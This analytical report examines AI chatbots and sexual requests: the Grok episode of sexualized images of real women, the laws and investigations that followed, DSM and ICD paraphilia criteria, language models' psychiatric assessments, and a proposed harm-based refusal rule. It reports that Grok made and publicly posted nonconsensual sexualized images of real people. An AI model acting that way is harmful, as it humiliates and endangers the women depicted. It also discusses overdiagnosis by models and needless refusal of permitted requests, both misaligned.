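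In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualized pictures even when users told it that the people in them had not consented, which is information a model often lacks.

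### Counting the images

The most quoted estimates come from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period.

| Who counted | What they examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | One AI model found images with women and another judged whether they were sexual; staff checked a selection | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million sexualized images of women |
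| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to all of Grok's images | 65%, or about 3 million sexualized images of men, women or children |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | An AI model described each image; the author checked 100 by hand | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over earlier research, so a newspaper's separate count is useful. The center's 65 percent came from a random sample of 20,000, which makes the sampling error less than one percentage point. The center's definition affects the result much more, because it counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, including jokes about men in bikinis and pictures that people requested of themselves. None of the three counts measured consent, so the 3 million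 figure doesn't show how many people were wronged or how many pictures wronged someone.

Sources differ on a widely repeated count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator reports it as about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in a day, while TechSpot refers to thousands every hour. The hourly version fits better with 1.8 million images in nine days, which is more than 8,000 an hour.

Bouchaud's data suggest that strangers made many of the requests. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95.3 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those replies, someone else had written the original post. These figures include people who only wanted Grok to answer a question. But at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, and "her", "remove" and "bikini" were common in those requests. Only 6 percent of the images showed a public figure whom the AI model recognized. Most of the others were probably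 of ordinary users or minor influencers.

### An ordinary wish and a stranger's photograph

Wanting to see an attractive woman undressed is a typical sexual interest by the DSM's definition. A man who uses Grok to make a picture of her undressed may not care whether she agrees, but ignoring a refusal is different from being aroused by it. The same distinction arises in the dispute over whether rapists have a paraphilia.

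Voyeuristic disorder is the nearest diagnosis, but it requires a lasting pattern of arousal. Someone who typed one request on New Year's Eve because everybody else was doing it has not shown such a pattern, and he may have wanted a laugh, attention or revenge more than sexual excitement. No one has assessed these users clinically, so the share with a paraphilic disorder is unknown, but there is no reason to think it was high.

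Personality traits may matter more than sexual interests, and a list of paraphilias would not include them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2022 study by Fido, Rao and Harper, which found that psychopathic traits, such as callousness, predicted people's willingness to make and share deepfake pornography.

A rule against unusual sexual requests would therefore have allowed most of these. A rule against explicit images would have done only slightly better, because it would have blocked the nudes but allowed the bikini pictures, which included many of the images that caused the outcry. As with the suggestive story about a named colleague, these requests were wrong because they used a real woman's likeness for a sexual purpose without her consent.

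### What it does to the people depicted

On 5 January, one woman wrote to Grok, "I didn't give you my permission," and told it to delete the picture immediately, in a post that Conger and colleagues quote. Grok's replies appeared in public, often beneath the photograph the woman had posted herself, where her friends and colleagues could see them.

More detailed accounts come from earlier cases. Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, has written that she went to hospital with palpitations after a fake pornographic video of her spread in 2018, and that she became more cautious about what she posted. McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand who had suffered image-based sexual abuse. Many described lasting disruption to their lives, withdrawal from other people, and a constant fear that the images would turn up again. Most of this research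 concerns genuine photographs, and a woman shown in a fake bikini picture may suffer much less than someone whose former partner publishes a real sex video. People who agree to be interviewed may also have been worse affected than other victims.

The pictures harm the people in them even if nobody believes they're real. Readers on X could see that Grok had made them, because the request was usually right above the picture. A woman shown in one still learned that a stranger could have her undressed in front of an audience. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped negotiate the EU's ban on undressing tools, described the tools' purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" real people, overwhelmingly women.

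The problem also extends beyond X. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the anonymous forum 4chan, where users request sexual pictures of real people and other users provide them. As on X, many of the targets were not famous.

### The laws and where the investigations stand

Three recent laws deal with sexual fakes of adults, and they differ in what they prohibit.

| Law | What it prohibits | A realistic nude that the maker keeps private | A stranger shown in a bikini |
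|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes, or threatening to | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| British creation offence | Making or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent | Covered | Doubtful, although underwear can count |
| EU ban in the AI Act | Supplying AI systems that make such images without adequate safeguards, or using a system for that purpose | The supplier may be liable; a private individual is not | Usually not covered |

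Much of the law against such images took effect only after Grok had produced them. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, but platforms' duty under it to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request began only in May 2026. Britain had already made it a crime to share intimate fakes, and the offence of creating them took effect in February 2026. The EU's ban on nudification apps began on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

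The EU's ban, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. It applies to systems built to produce such material, and to general systems if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get it from them without much technical work and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The rule for general systems seems designed for products like Grok, which xAI did not sell as an undressing tool. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not count people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers, so the burden falls mainly on companies.

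The day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

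The European Commission is also investigating X under an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but it has not reached a decision. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just better enforcement of the law it had. The older law can reach X because of the platform's size, so it would be less useful against a small website that only makes fake nude images of people.

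Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its own case on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case is still open. Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and has made no provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation. British law can still punish a person who uses Grok to make such an image privately.

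California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) quotes him describing an "avalanche" of images. Minnesota went further and banned undressing technology itself.

### xAI's defence and the argument from free expression

X first said that users were responsible, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Users are to blame for what they ask for, but Grok made the pictures and posted them from its own account. The number of pictures fell sharply once X restricted the feature. The company could have prevented much of the harm, which punishing individual users could not have done.

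xAI has a better argument against Minnesota's law. It sued the state in July 2026, a few days before the law took effect. Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, quotes the complaint's charge that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the law bans technology for generating images with a realistic "intimate part" that the original did not show, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI objects that the pictures need not be sexual or even suggestive, as Coleman (2026), in *Musk’s X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*, reports.

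With penalties of that size, a cautious company will block anything close to the legal limit, including medical illustrations and pictures that adults want of themselves. Satire is another concern, since artists have drawn rulers naked for centuries. The EU's wording avoids some of these problems by covering only realistic material to which the person shown hasn't consented, so a cartoon of a naked president remains legal. A realistic fake would be illegal, which someone who values political satire highly might regret.

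In September, the judge refused to block Minnesota's law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI has appealed, but a win would show only that Minnesota may not impose this ban. xAI could still make Grok refuse these requests, and the women in the pictures would have the same reasons to want it to.

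### Whether making a picture is acting with someone

Under Criterion B in DSM-5, a man with a voyeuristic interest has a disorder if he has acted on it with a nonconsenting person. Suppose he used to watch his neighbours through their windows, but for the past year has only put their holiday photographs through an undressing tool. DSM-5 came out long before such tools were common, and it doesn't make clear whether making the pictures counts as acting on his interest with the neighbours.

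Using Grok to make a sexual image of a real woman arguably counts as acting on a sexual urge with a nonconsenting person, which is one way to meet Criterion B. The criterion has never required touching, and a voyeur's victim may never learn that he was there. But a voyeur sees his neighbour's actual body, while a man using Grok sees one that software has made up. In that respect he is more like someone who fantasizes about a neighbour, and fantasies alone do not meet this part of the criterion. The case is clearer if he has Grok post the picture under the woman's own photograph, because he is then imposing something sexual on a particular person who will probably see it, much as an exhibitionist does.

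This uncertainty may not matter much to a clinician, because the man's history would usually settle the diagnosis. It would matter more to a developer who borrowed Criterion B. On a narrow reading of "acting with", making the pictures would involve no nonconsenting person. A broad reading would include the woman, but the diagnosis would still apply only to users who had a paraphilia.

The DSM's concern with consent is about people who have not agreed to be touched, watched or exposed to something. A developer can apply the same concern to pictures, but it has to ask whether the person agreed to that particular use of her likeness. A woman who posts a photograph from the beach has agreed to let people see her in a swimsuit, but not to let them make a new picture of her naked. The EU's ban explicitly requires consent to the generation or manipulation itself.

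It is harder to say whether a picture that nobody else ever sees wrongs the woman in it. Most people would not say that a private fantasy about her does, but a picture lasts longer and can leak. British law makes creating it a crime, while the Take It Down Act applies only when someone publishes it or threatens to. A developer can decide what its model should refuse without resolving that disagreement. It cannot know that the user will keep the picture to himself, and a leak could hurt the woman far more than a refusal would hurt him.

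## A user who says a sexual interest troubles them

In an invented conversation, a man asks a chatbot for stories about women in long leather boots. The chatbot writes them, since the characters are consenting adults and the stories hurt nobody. He comes back most nights for several weeks. Then he says he has been staying up until three and is exhausted, and that his girlfriend has moved into the spare room because of it. He asks whether he is ill.

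Under DSM-5, damage to his sleep and his relationship could make his fetish a fetishistic disorder. The criteria include distress and impairment because they are reasons to treat someone. Whether they are also reasons for the chatbot to stop writing the stories depends on how a refusal would affect him.

### What he might have

Fetishistic disorder is only one possibility. ICD-11 also has a diagnosis for people who cannot control their sexual behaviour, compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. Turner, Briken and colleagues (2022), in *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, set out its requirements. The person must have failed to control intense, repetitive sexual urges over an extended period, such as six months, in at least one of these ways:

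- Sex has become so central that they neglect their health or responsibilities.
- They have tried many times to cut down and failed.
- They carry on despite consequences such as repeated break-ups.
- They carry on although they get little or no satisfaction from it.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment. DSM-5 has no equivalent because the American Psychiatric Association left out a similar proposal, even though it had done well in a field trial.

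This diagnosis does not depend on what arouses a person. A man who stayed up until three every morning reading conventional love stories could meet the requirements, but a boot fetish alone would not. The diagnosis might also apply to the untroubled shoe fetishist who lost his job, if he had been unable to stop looking for shoes.

The condition is fairly common. In a German study of 4,633 people that Turner and colleagues cite, 4.9 percent of men and 3.0 percent of women had met the ICD-11 requirements at some point in their lives. Estimates for problematic pornography use vary far more, from 3.2 to 16.6 percent across 42 countries, according to *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*.

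The man may also have no disorder. Perhaps the relationship was already failing, he can't sleep because of it, and he reads the stories because he is awake.

### What a clinician would do

The table compares what a clinician could do for this man with what the chatbot has.

| Step | Clinician | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks follow-up questions and watches how he answers | His typed messages, and his replies if it asks questions |
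| History over six months | Finds out when the habit began, and how often and how long he does it | Past requests, if it can see them, but nothing he does elsewhere |
| Other explanations | Reviews his mood, drugs and medicines, and can order tests | Whatever he mentions or agrees to answer |
| Shame or impairment | Asks what exactly troubles him, and can speak to his girlfriend if he agrees | His own account |
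| Follow-up | Books another appointment and notices if he misses it | Usually nothing unless he returns |
| Confidentiality | Has a professional duty, with exceptions such as serious danger to someone | The company's privacy terms |

Engel, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for Diagnosing and Quantifying treatment outcomes in clinical trials*, advise against diagnosing compulsive sexual behaviour from questionnaires alone, because shame, denial and misunderstood questions affect the answers. They want an experienced interviewer to find out whether the unusual interest or the loss of control causes most of the distress. They also recommend recording frequency and duration separately, since one person may look at pornography briefly every day and another for hours once a week. Their advice is for clinical trials, which need stricter standards than an ordinary appointment, but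 the same questions would help this man. His few weeks of requests fall well short of six months, unless the habit began before he found the chatbot.

The search for other explanations matters most, because some of them are urgent and a chatbot that simply refuses a request about the interest would miss them. A man who sleeps four hours a night, feels wonderful and thinks constantly about sex may be starting a manic episode. Turner and colleagues also list cocaine, frontal brain injuries, some forms of dementia, and drugs that imitate dopamine, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease and restless legs. In a study of more than 3,000 people with Parkinson's, 13.6 percent had at least one problem with impulse control, such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. In a smaller study, 83 percent of patients with such problems no longer met the criteria after they reduced or stopped the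 drug. That study had no comparison group, so the change in medication may not explain all of the improvement. A user who takes one of these medicines should speak promptly to the doctor who prescribed it, and not stop it on his own.

Telling shame from impairment is harder. Under ICD-11, distress caused by stigma doesn't count towards a diagnosis when the interest is consensual. Similarly, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval isn't enough to diagnose compulsive sexual behaviour. *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* describes a model in which people can become distressed about pornography because they have lost control of their use or because they think it is wrong. Engel and colleagues suggest that moral disapproval is a more likely explanation if someone reports severe problems but rarely does the thing that worries them.

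People's belief that they are ill is therefore weak evidence that they are. *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction* reports that believing oneself addicted to pornography is consistently linked to psychological distress, but a sincere belief can still be wrong. In an American survey that Turner and colleagues cite, 11 percent of men agreed that they were addicted to pornography, while many clinicians estimate that 3 to 6 percent of people have a diagnosable disorder.

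Both problems can occur together. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, a 25-year-old man says he spends more time on pornography than he used to and has looked at things he "would have once found disgusting". A clinician would need to ask him whether the time or the disgust bothers him more.

Users may also misjudge how private a chatbot is. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Many had disclosed sensitive details, and participants often misunderstood what companies do with their data. Kaleva and colleagues also cite interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, many of whom wrongly assumed that American medical privacy law protected them. Before asking clinical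 questions, a chatbot should explain that it does not have a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

### How little a request reveals

A chatbot that tried to judge the man from his first request would usually be wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 percent of users have a fetishistic disorder, that half of them ask for fetish stories, and that 5 percent of everyone else does too. Among 10,000 users, 100 have the disorder and 50 of them ask. Of the other 9,900, 495 ask. The share of those asking who have the disorder is:

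50 / (50 + 495) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percent

If a chatbot refused every user who said a sexual interest troubled them, to avoid reinforcing a disorder, it would turn away about ten people without a disorder for every person with one.

The result depends heavily on how common the disorder is. Do Canto, Jordani and colleagues (*Compulsive sexual behavior disorder and paraphilic disorders*, 2026) surveyed 5,227 Brazilian adults online, and about 14 percent reported a paraphilic interest that had lasted more than six months and caused distress or impairment. Suppose 14 percent of 10,000 users had the disorder, and half of them and 5 percent of the others still asked. Then 700 people with the disorder and 430 without it would ask, so about 62 percent of those asking would have it.

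The Brazilian figure is almost certainly too high for this purpose. It covers every paraphilic disorder, not only fetishes, and it comes from volunteers who diagnosed themselves by answering a questionnaire. About 94 percent of them reported some paraphilic interest, but for voyeurism they only had to say whether the idea had ever aroused them. Nobody knows the right figure for a chatbot's users, so a developer can't know how much a request reveals about the user.

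The man's remark about his sleep and his girlfriend is much better evidence. Suppose that, among people who ask for fetish stories, those with the disorder are ten times as likely as the others to say something like this. Using the original 1 percent figure, the odds that he has the disorder would rise from 50:495 to 500:495, or about even. The chatbot would then have good reason to take him seriously, but not to tell him he has a disorder.

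Even with a good questionnaire, many of the people flagged may not be at high risk. Do Canto and colleagues used a 19-question screen for compulsive sexual behaviour that, in earlier research, correctly cleared 99.1 percent of people who were not at high risk. But most people are not at high risk, so the few it wrongly flagged still made up about a quarter of everyone it flagged.

### How well language models assess patients

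Language models diagnose well when someone has already written up the case. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (2026), Sarma, Hanss and colleagues gave four models 106 teaching cases based on the DSM's 2022 revision. The models found between 73 and 82 percent of the correct diagnoses, and between 53 and 78 percent of the diagnoses they proposed were correct. OpenAI's o3-pro, which now has successors, had the best results.

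One of the 106 cases described a person with no disorder, and every model diagnosed that person with a disorder. A single case proves little, but this kind of mistake matters most for someone who asks whether he is ill. Sarma and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people diagnosing themselves online, because far fewer of those people are ill.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of overdiagnosis. In the study, language models interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran by text, and two psychologists then read the transcripts. In 58 cases, the psychologists decided that the transcript supported no diagnosis. A model with simple instructions agreed in 27 of those cases and proposed a diagnosis in the other 31. A system built for the task, with detailed instructions and access to ICD-11, agreed in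 39. The psychologists also withheld a diagnosis when a transcript contained too little information, so the 58 people were not necessarily healthy.

Models can be more cautious when they have an explicit way to express uncertainty. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, on three interviews with an actor playing a patient. Each rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. The best models were right 72 percent of the time and outperformed about 64 percent of the clinicians. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while the leading model more often chose "impossible to assess".

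That was often sensible, because the clinicians watched videos and the models read only transcripts. Some signs, such as restlessness or a flat expression, are hard to judge from text. The man with the boots may type "I'm fine" while looking exhausted.

Interviewing is a separate skill, and an ordinary model may stop asking questions too early. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model on simulated patients, then compared it with the untrained version in 120 text interviews in which psychiatrists played the patients. The untrained model typically took 8 turns and the trained one 60. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which model they were judging, rated the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 33 percent of the untrained model's interviews and 68 percent of the trained model's.

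In a separate test with simulated patients, the trained model still missed at least one critical question in 60.6 percent of interviews, compared with 96.9 percent for the untrained one. The standard was strict, since missing one topic on a long checklist counted as a failure. But both models had detailed instructions to take a history, which a chatbot that someone is using to write stories does not have.

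The research barely covers sexual complaints. Lenz and colleagues used interviews about depression, mania and schizophrenia, and nearly all the diagnoses the psychologists proposed in the Iranian study concerned mood, anxiety or stress. A model might do worse when a patient is ashamed to describe his problem, though it might also do better than a person who is embarrassed to hear about it. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* reports a test with written cases, some of which mentioned sexual trauma that was irrelevant to the diagnosis. When they had to pick one diagnosis, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude always picked the right one, but the trauma sometimes distracted Meta's Llama.

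### What a chatbot with a long memory could do

Chatbots may close much of the gap with clinicians. A chatbot that remembers its users could have months of this man's own words, while a psychiatrist may see him for an hour. Engel and colleagues note that people struggle to recall how much time they spend on a sexual habit, but a chatbot with dated records would not have to rely on his memory for the hours he spent with it. Schmidgall and colleagues' results suggest that training can also make a model much better at asking questions. The standard clinicians set is also modest, as the disagreements among Florida's evaluators showed.

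This is a strong argument for letting chatbots help people work out what is wrong, but a weaker one for letting them diagnose users who have not asked. A long record of boot stories could belong to a novelist or to two people who share an account, and it does not show whether the habit harms anyone's life. Better memory also means the company holds more intimate information, which could leak. Most importantly, even a correct diagnosis would not mean the chatbot should refuse.

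OpenAI's usage policies also discourage businesses from screening users in this way. They forbid customers to classify people by behaviour or traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes", and to predict crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists a similar European ban on crime prediction. A companion app would probably break the rule on classifying people if it used their story requests to label them as having a paraphilic disorder, and would probably break both of OpenAI's rules if it used that label to flag likely sex offenders.

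OpenAI also bars customers from offering tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. An app that told the man he had fetishistic disorder might well break this rule too. These rules apply to OpenAI's customers and don't determine how ChatGPT itself should answer him. They still allow an app to give him general information and suggest that he see a professional.

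### Why he might ask a chatbot

Few people tell a professional about a sexual interest. In Do Canto and colleagues' survey, fewer than 6 percent of respondents had told a therapist, physician or teacher about theirs, although nearly half had told a friend or acquaintance. People already tell chatbots about other problems they otherwise keep to themselves. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 19.2 percent of young Americans surveyed had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3 percent of that group had told nobody.

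People seem to find sex harder to discuss than other relationship topics, even with a chatbot. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+. Only 12 percent of the LGBTQ+ respondents had asked or would ask a chatbot for tips on preparing for a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39 percent for the other relationship questions. One respondent found the idea "gross". Others valued chatbots because they had no one else to ask, could not afford a therapist or had not come out. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and consisted of volunteers on a survey site, but the reasons are believable. A man who has told nobody about his fetish may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons.

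Chatbots can give good advice about sex. *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* describes how four chatbots answered a fictional gay man's questions about sex after prostate cancer. Their answers were inclusive and mostly sound but contained some errors, including in links to support groups. According to *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights*, young adults in Kenya felt more confident discussing their sexual feelings and needs after using a chatbot designed for sexual health. However, improving confidence is easier than improving health, and evidence on whether such chatbots change behaviour remains limited.

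Some of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents worried that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot could do that here by assuring this man that his fetish is harmless and that his girlfriend should be more open-minded. The fetish may well be harmless, but he asked because his life is getting worse.

### Whether to go on writing the stories

Refusing might help him. If the stories are keeping him awake, a chatbot that stops writing them removes the temptation, at least for that night. Refusing might also do nothing, because he can find similar stories elsewhere in a minute. Or it might make him feel worse, if he takes it as confirmation that something about him is disgusting.

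Researchers do not seem to have tested which of these happens with chatbots, but studies of drinking offer a rough comparison. *Profiles of Alcohol Use Disorders, Problematic Pornography Use, and Compulsive Sexual Behavior* notes that guilt leads some people to drink less harmfully, but may make things worse for those who already have an alcohol use disorder. If sexual habits work similarly, shame would be least likely to help the people with the most serious problems. This is speculative, but it is a reason to avoid refusals that sound judgmental.

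The chatbot should first answer his question. It can tell him that a fetish is not in itself an illness, that it cannot diagnose him, and that losing sleep and perhaps a relationship is reason enough to see a doctor or a sex therapist, even without a diagnosis. It can ask about his mood, medicines and drug use, and whether his interest in boots troubles him or only the time he spends on it. If he does have compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, Turner and colleagues recommend starting with education about the condition and psychotherapy, and adding medicine in some cases, though they note that there have been few randomized trials of treatments.

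The chatbot should then ask him whether he wants the stories to stop. If he does, it can agree to refuse them, or to refuse them after midnight, and remind him of the agreement if he asks again at two. A deployer could prevent him from lifting the limit until the next day, as some gambling sites do with deposit limits. Because he chose this refusal himself, it is much less likely to shame him. If he would rather keep the stories and go to bed earlier, that is a reasonable choice for an adult.

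A companion app should be careful not to profit from his loss of control, for example by sending him a notification every evening with a new story about boots after he has said that he can't stop. OpenAI's policies forbid customers to use its services to "exploit people's vulnerabilities", which arguably covers this.

### Restricting one's own breathing

The hardest case is a practice that could kill the user. Suppose the man is aroused by restricting his own breathing, and he does it alone and enjoys it. The ICD-11 criteria include the risk of death, but a chatbot that followed the DSM and treated the practice as a problem only if it caused distress or impairment would miss the danger.

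If he asks how to do it, the chatbot should refuse to explain any technique. A person whose brain is short of oxygen can lose consciousness with little warning, and if he is alone, nobody is there to save him. OpenAI's ban on facilitating self-harm may cover such instructions, but the company doesn't say whether self-harm includes a practice the user doesn't intend as harm.

The most useful safety information for this user is that restricting his breathing can kill without warning and that he should not do it, and the chatbot can tell him this without describing a method. Someone who values personal freedom could object that adults may take risks with their own lives, and that we teach people to climb mountains. Someone who works in public health could add that people who are going to do it anyway would be safer with good information. These are serious objections, but a climbing lesson makes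 climbing much safer, whereas no instructions make it safe to restrict one's breathing alone. A partner's presence would not make it safe either, since the practice can still cause brain damage or death.

The chatbot should refuse to help with the technique but keep talking with him. It should ask him directly whether he ever wants to die, because a person may use a sexual explanation to hide a suicidal plan. If he is in immediate danger, it should urge him to stop and call the emergency services. Otherwise it can encourage him to talk to a doctor or a sex therapist, and ask whether something else would satisfy the same interest with less risk.

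Stories about the practice are harder to judge. A chatbot can usually include such a death in a crime novel if it leaves out the method, as with the drugged drink in a thriller. But if a user has said that he does this alone, the chatbot should not write him erotic stories that make it attractive, even if it might write them for someone else. Such a story would encourage something that could kill him that night, and he loses very little if the chatbot offers him a different one. These reasons hold even though there is no good evidence that the story would lead him to do it again, and he may find one elsewhere.

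A rule about refusals will not help if the chatbot never finds out about the practice. Schmidgall and colleagues tested their trained model on 256 simulated patients designed to be difficult, and in 12.9 percent of cases it failed to send someone in serious danger to urgent care. The failures often involved patients who hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. A filter that checks replies for harmful content would miss these failures because the replies contain nothing harmful. If a user asks only why he keeps waking up hoarse with bloodshot eyes and marks on his neck, the chatbot needs to ask how he got the marks.

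## A harm-based rule tried on sample requests

A harm-based rule has to specify whose harm counts and what to check first. The rule below does this with five questions, asked in order. It is an illustration and does not come from any company's policy.

1. Does the content sexualise a minor? If so, refuse, whoever is asking.
2. Does it depict a real person sexually without that person's consent? If so, refuse.
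3. Would the answer help someone act against an unwilling person? If so, refuse.
4. Is the user an adult who wants this, in a setting that allows it? If not, leave out the sexual content.
5. Is there a serious physical danger that calls for information more than refusal? If so, give the safety information, but leave out any technique that no instructions could make safe.

If none of the answers gives a reason to hold back, the system writes what the user asked for.

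The questions about minors, real people and unwilling people come first because neither the user nor the deployer can consent on someone else's behalf. The question of whether the product allows erotica comes later because the deployer can decide that. A ban on erotica should not stop the system from helping, for example, a fifteen-year-old on a homework app who asks about contraception or writes that a friend has stopped breathing.

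A chatbot can rarely check whether someone has consented. If a user asks for a sexual picture of an identifiable woman, the chatbot should assume she hasn't consented unless it has good evidence otherwise, because she isn't in the conversation to object.

### Ten requests under four rules

The table compares this rule with the atypicality-based and explicitness-based rules, and with a literal reading of Criterion B, under which an AI system would refuse users who are distressed or impaired by their unusual interest or who have acted on it with a nonconsenting person. Every request except the one on the homework app comes from an adult using a service that allows erotica.

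| Request | Harm-based rule | Atypicality-based rule | Explicitness-based rule | Criterion B, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual but not graphic story about a child | Refuse | Refuse | Write | Write, if the user is untroubled and has never acted |
| A sexual but not graphic scene in which an adult plays a child | Refuse, but discuss the practice | Refuse | Write | Write |
| A picture of a named colleague in a bikini, without her consent | Refuse | Make | Make | Unclear |
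| How to watch a neighbour undress | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer, if the user has never done it |
| How to wear down a date who has said no to ordinary sex | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A graphic love scene, on a homework app | Refuse | Write | Refuse | Write |
| A mild story about a foot fetish | Write | Refuse | Write | Write |
| Another mild boot story, for a man who is losing sleep over them | Write, and offer a limit | Refuse | Write | Refuse |
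| How to tie up a willing partner with rope safely | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| How to restrict one's own breathing, alone | Refuse the technique and warn | Refuse | Answer | Answer, if the user is untroubled |

These are requests on which the rules disagree, so the table doesn't show how often they would disagree in ordinary use.

The foot-fetish story is the simplest case. Its characters are fictional, nobody is hurt, and the user wants it, so the only objection is that it is unusual. Refusing the question about rope would be worse than refusing the story, because the couple will probably tie each other up anyway. They are safer if they know to keep rope off the neck, keep something nearby that can cut it, and untie an arm that goes numb. Restricting one's own breathing while alone is also unusual, but the rule treats that request differently because advice can't make the practice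 safe.

Under Criterion B, a clinician assessing a person's history checks whether they have acted on an urge. This is a minor flaw in a clinic, but a chatbot that applied the criterion literally would help a man spy on his neighbour the first time and refuse him the second. Under the atypicality-based rule, the chatbot would correctly refuse him both times, but it would also refuse to write a story about a fictional couple who enjoy being watched.

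The other three rules don't protect the date who has said no, because the man wants ordinary sex, his question isn't graphic, and Criterion B covers only the unusual urges described in Criterion A. It's unclear whether Criterion B covers the bikini picture, because making an image may or may not count as acting on an urge with the woman in it.

The man with the boots would lose his stories under Criterion B because he admitted he was losing sleep. The harm-based rule lets him decide whether the stories should stop. If he were refused, he might not mention his troubles again.

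A love scene on a homework app is less obviously harmful, since many seventeen-year-olds have read one. The case for leaving it out depends partly on protecting younger children and partly on the deployer's right to decide what its product is for, which isn't about harm. The harm-based rule would allow the same scene for an adult on a service for adults, but the explicitness-based rule would refuse it there too.

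Adult age-play, in which one partner pretends to be a child, is a harder case. Two adults who do this in private are not abusing anyone, and a chatbot can talk with them about agreeing on limits. But a sexual scene in which a character talks and behaves as a child gives its readers sexual content about a child. Stating that the character is really thirty changes little about what they read or how an offender could use it. Under the rule, a chatbot therefore refuses to write the scene, even though some adults who ask for it are doing nothing harmful. It doesn't refuse a story merely because one adult is much older than the other.

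### Mill and Feinberg on harm to others

The idea behind the rule comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may interfere with a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* names H.L.A. Hart, Joel Feinberg and Joseph Raz as the main philosophers who later revised the principle.

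Feinberg's version is the most useful here because he defined harm narrowly. In his sense, one person harms another by setting back their interests and wronging them in doing so. Consent usually removes the wrong, so a boxer hurt in a fair fight has not been wronged, and neither has a woman who agrees to be tied up. The colleague in the bikini picture may be wronged even if she never finds out, because she has an interest in controlling sexual uses of her likeness.

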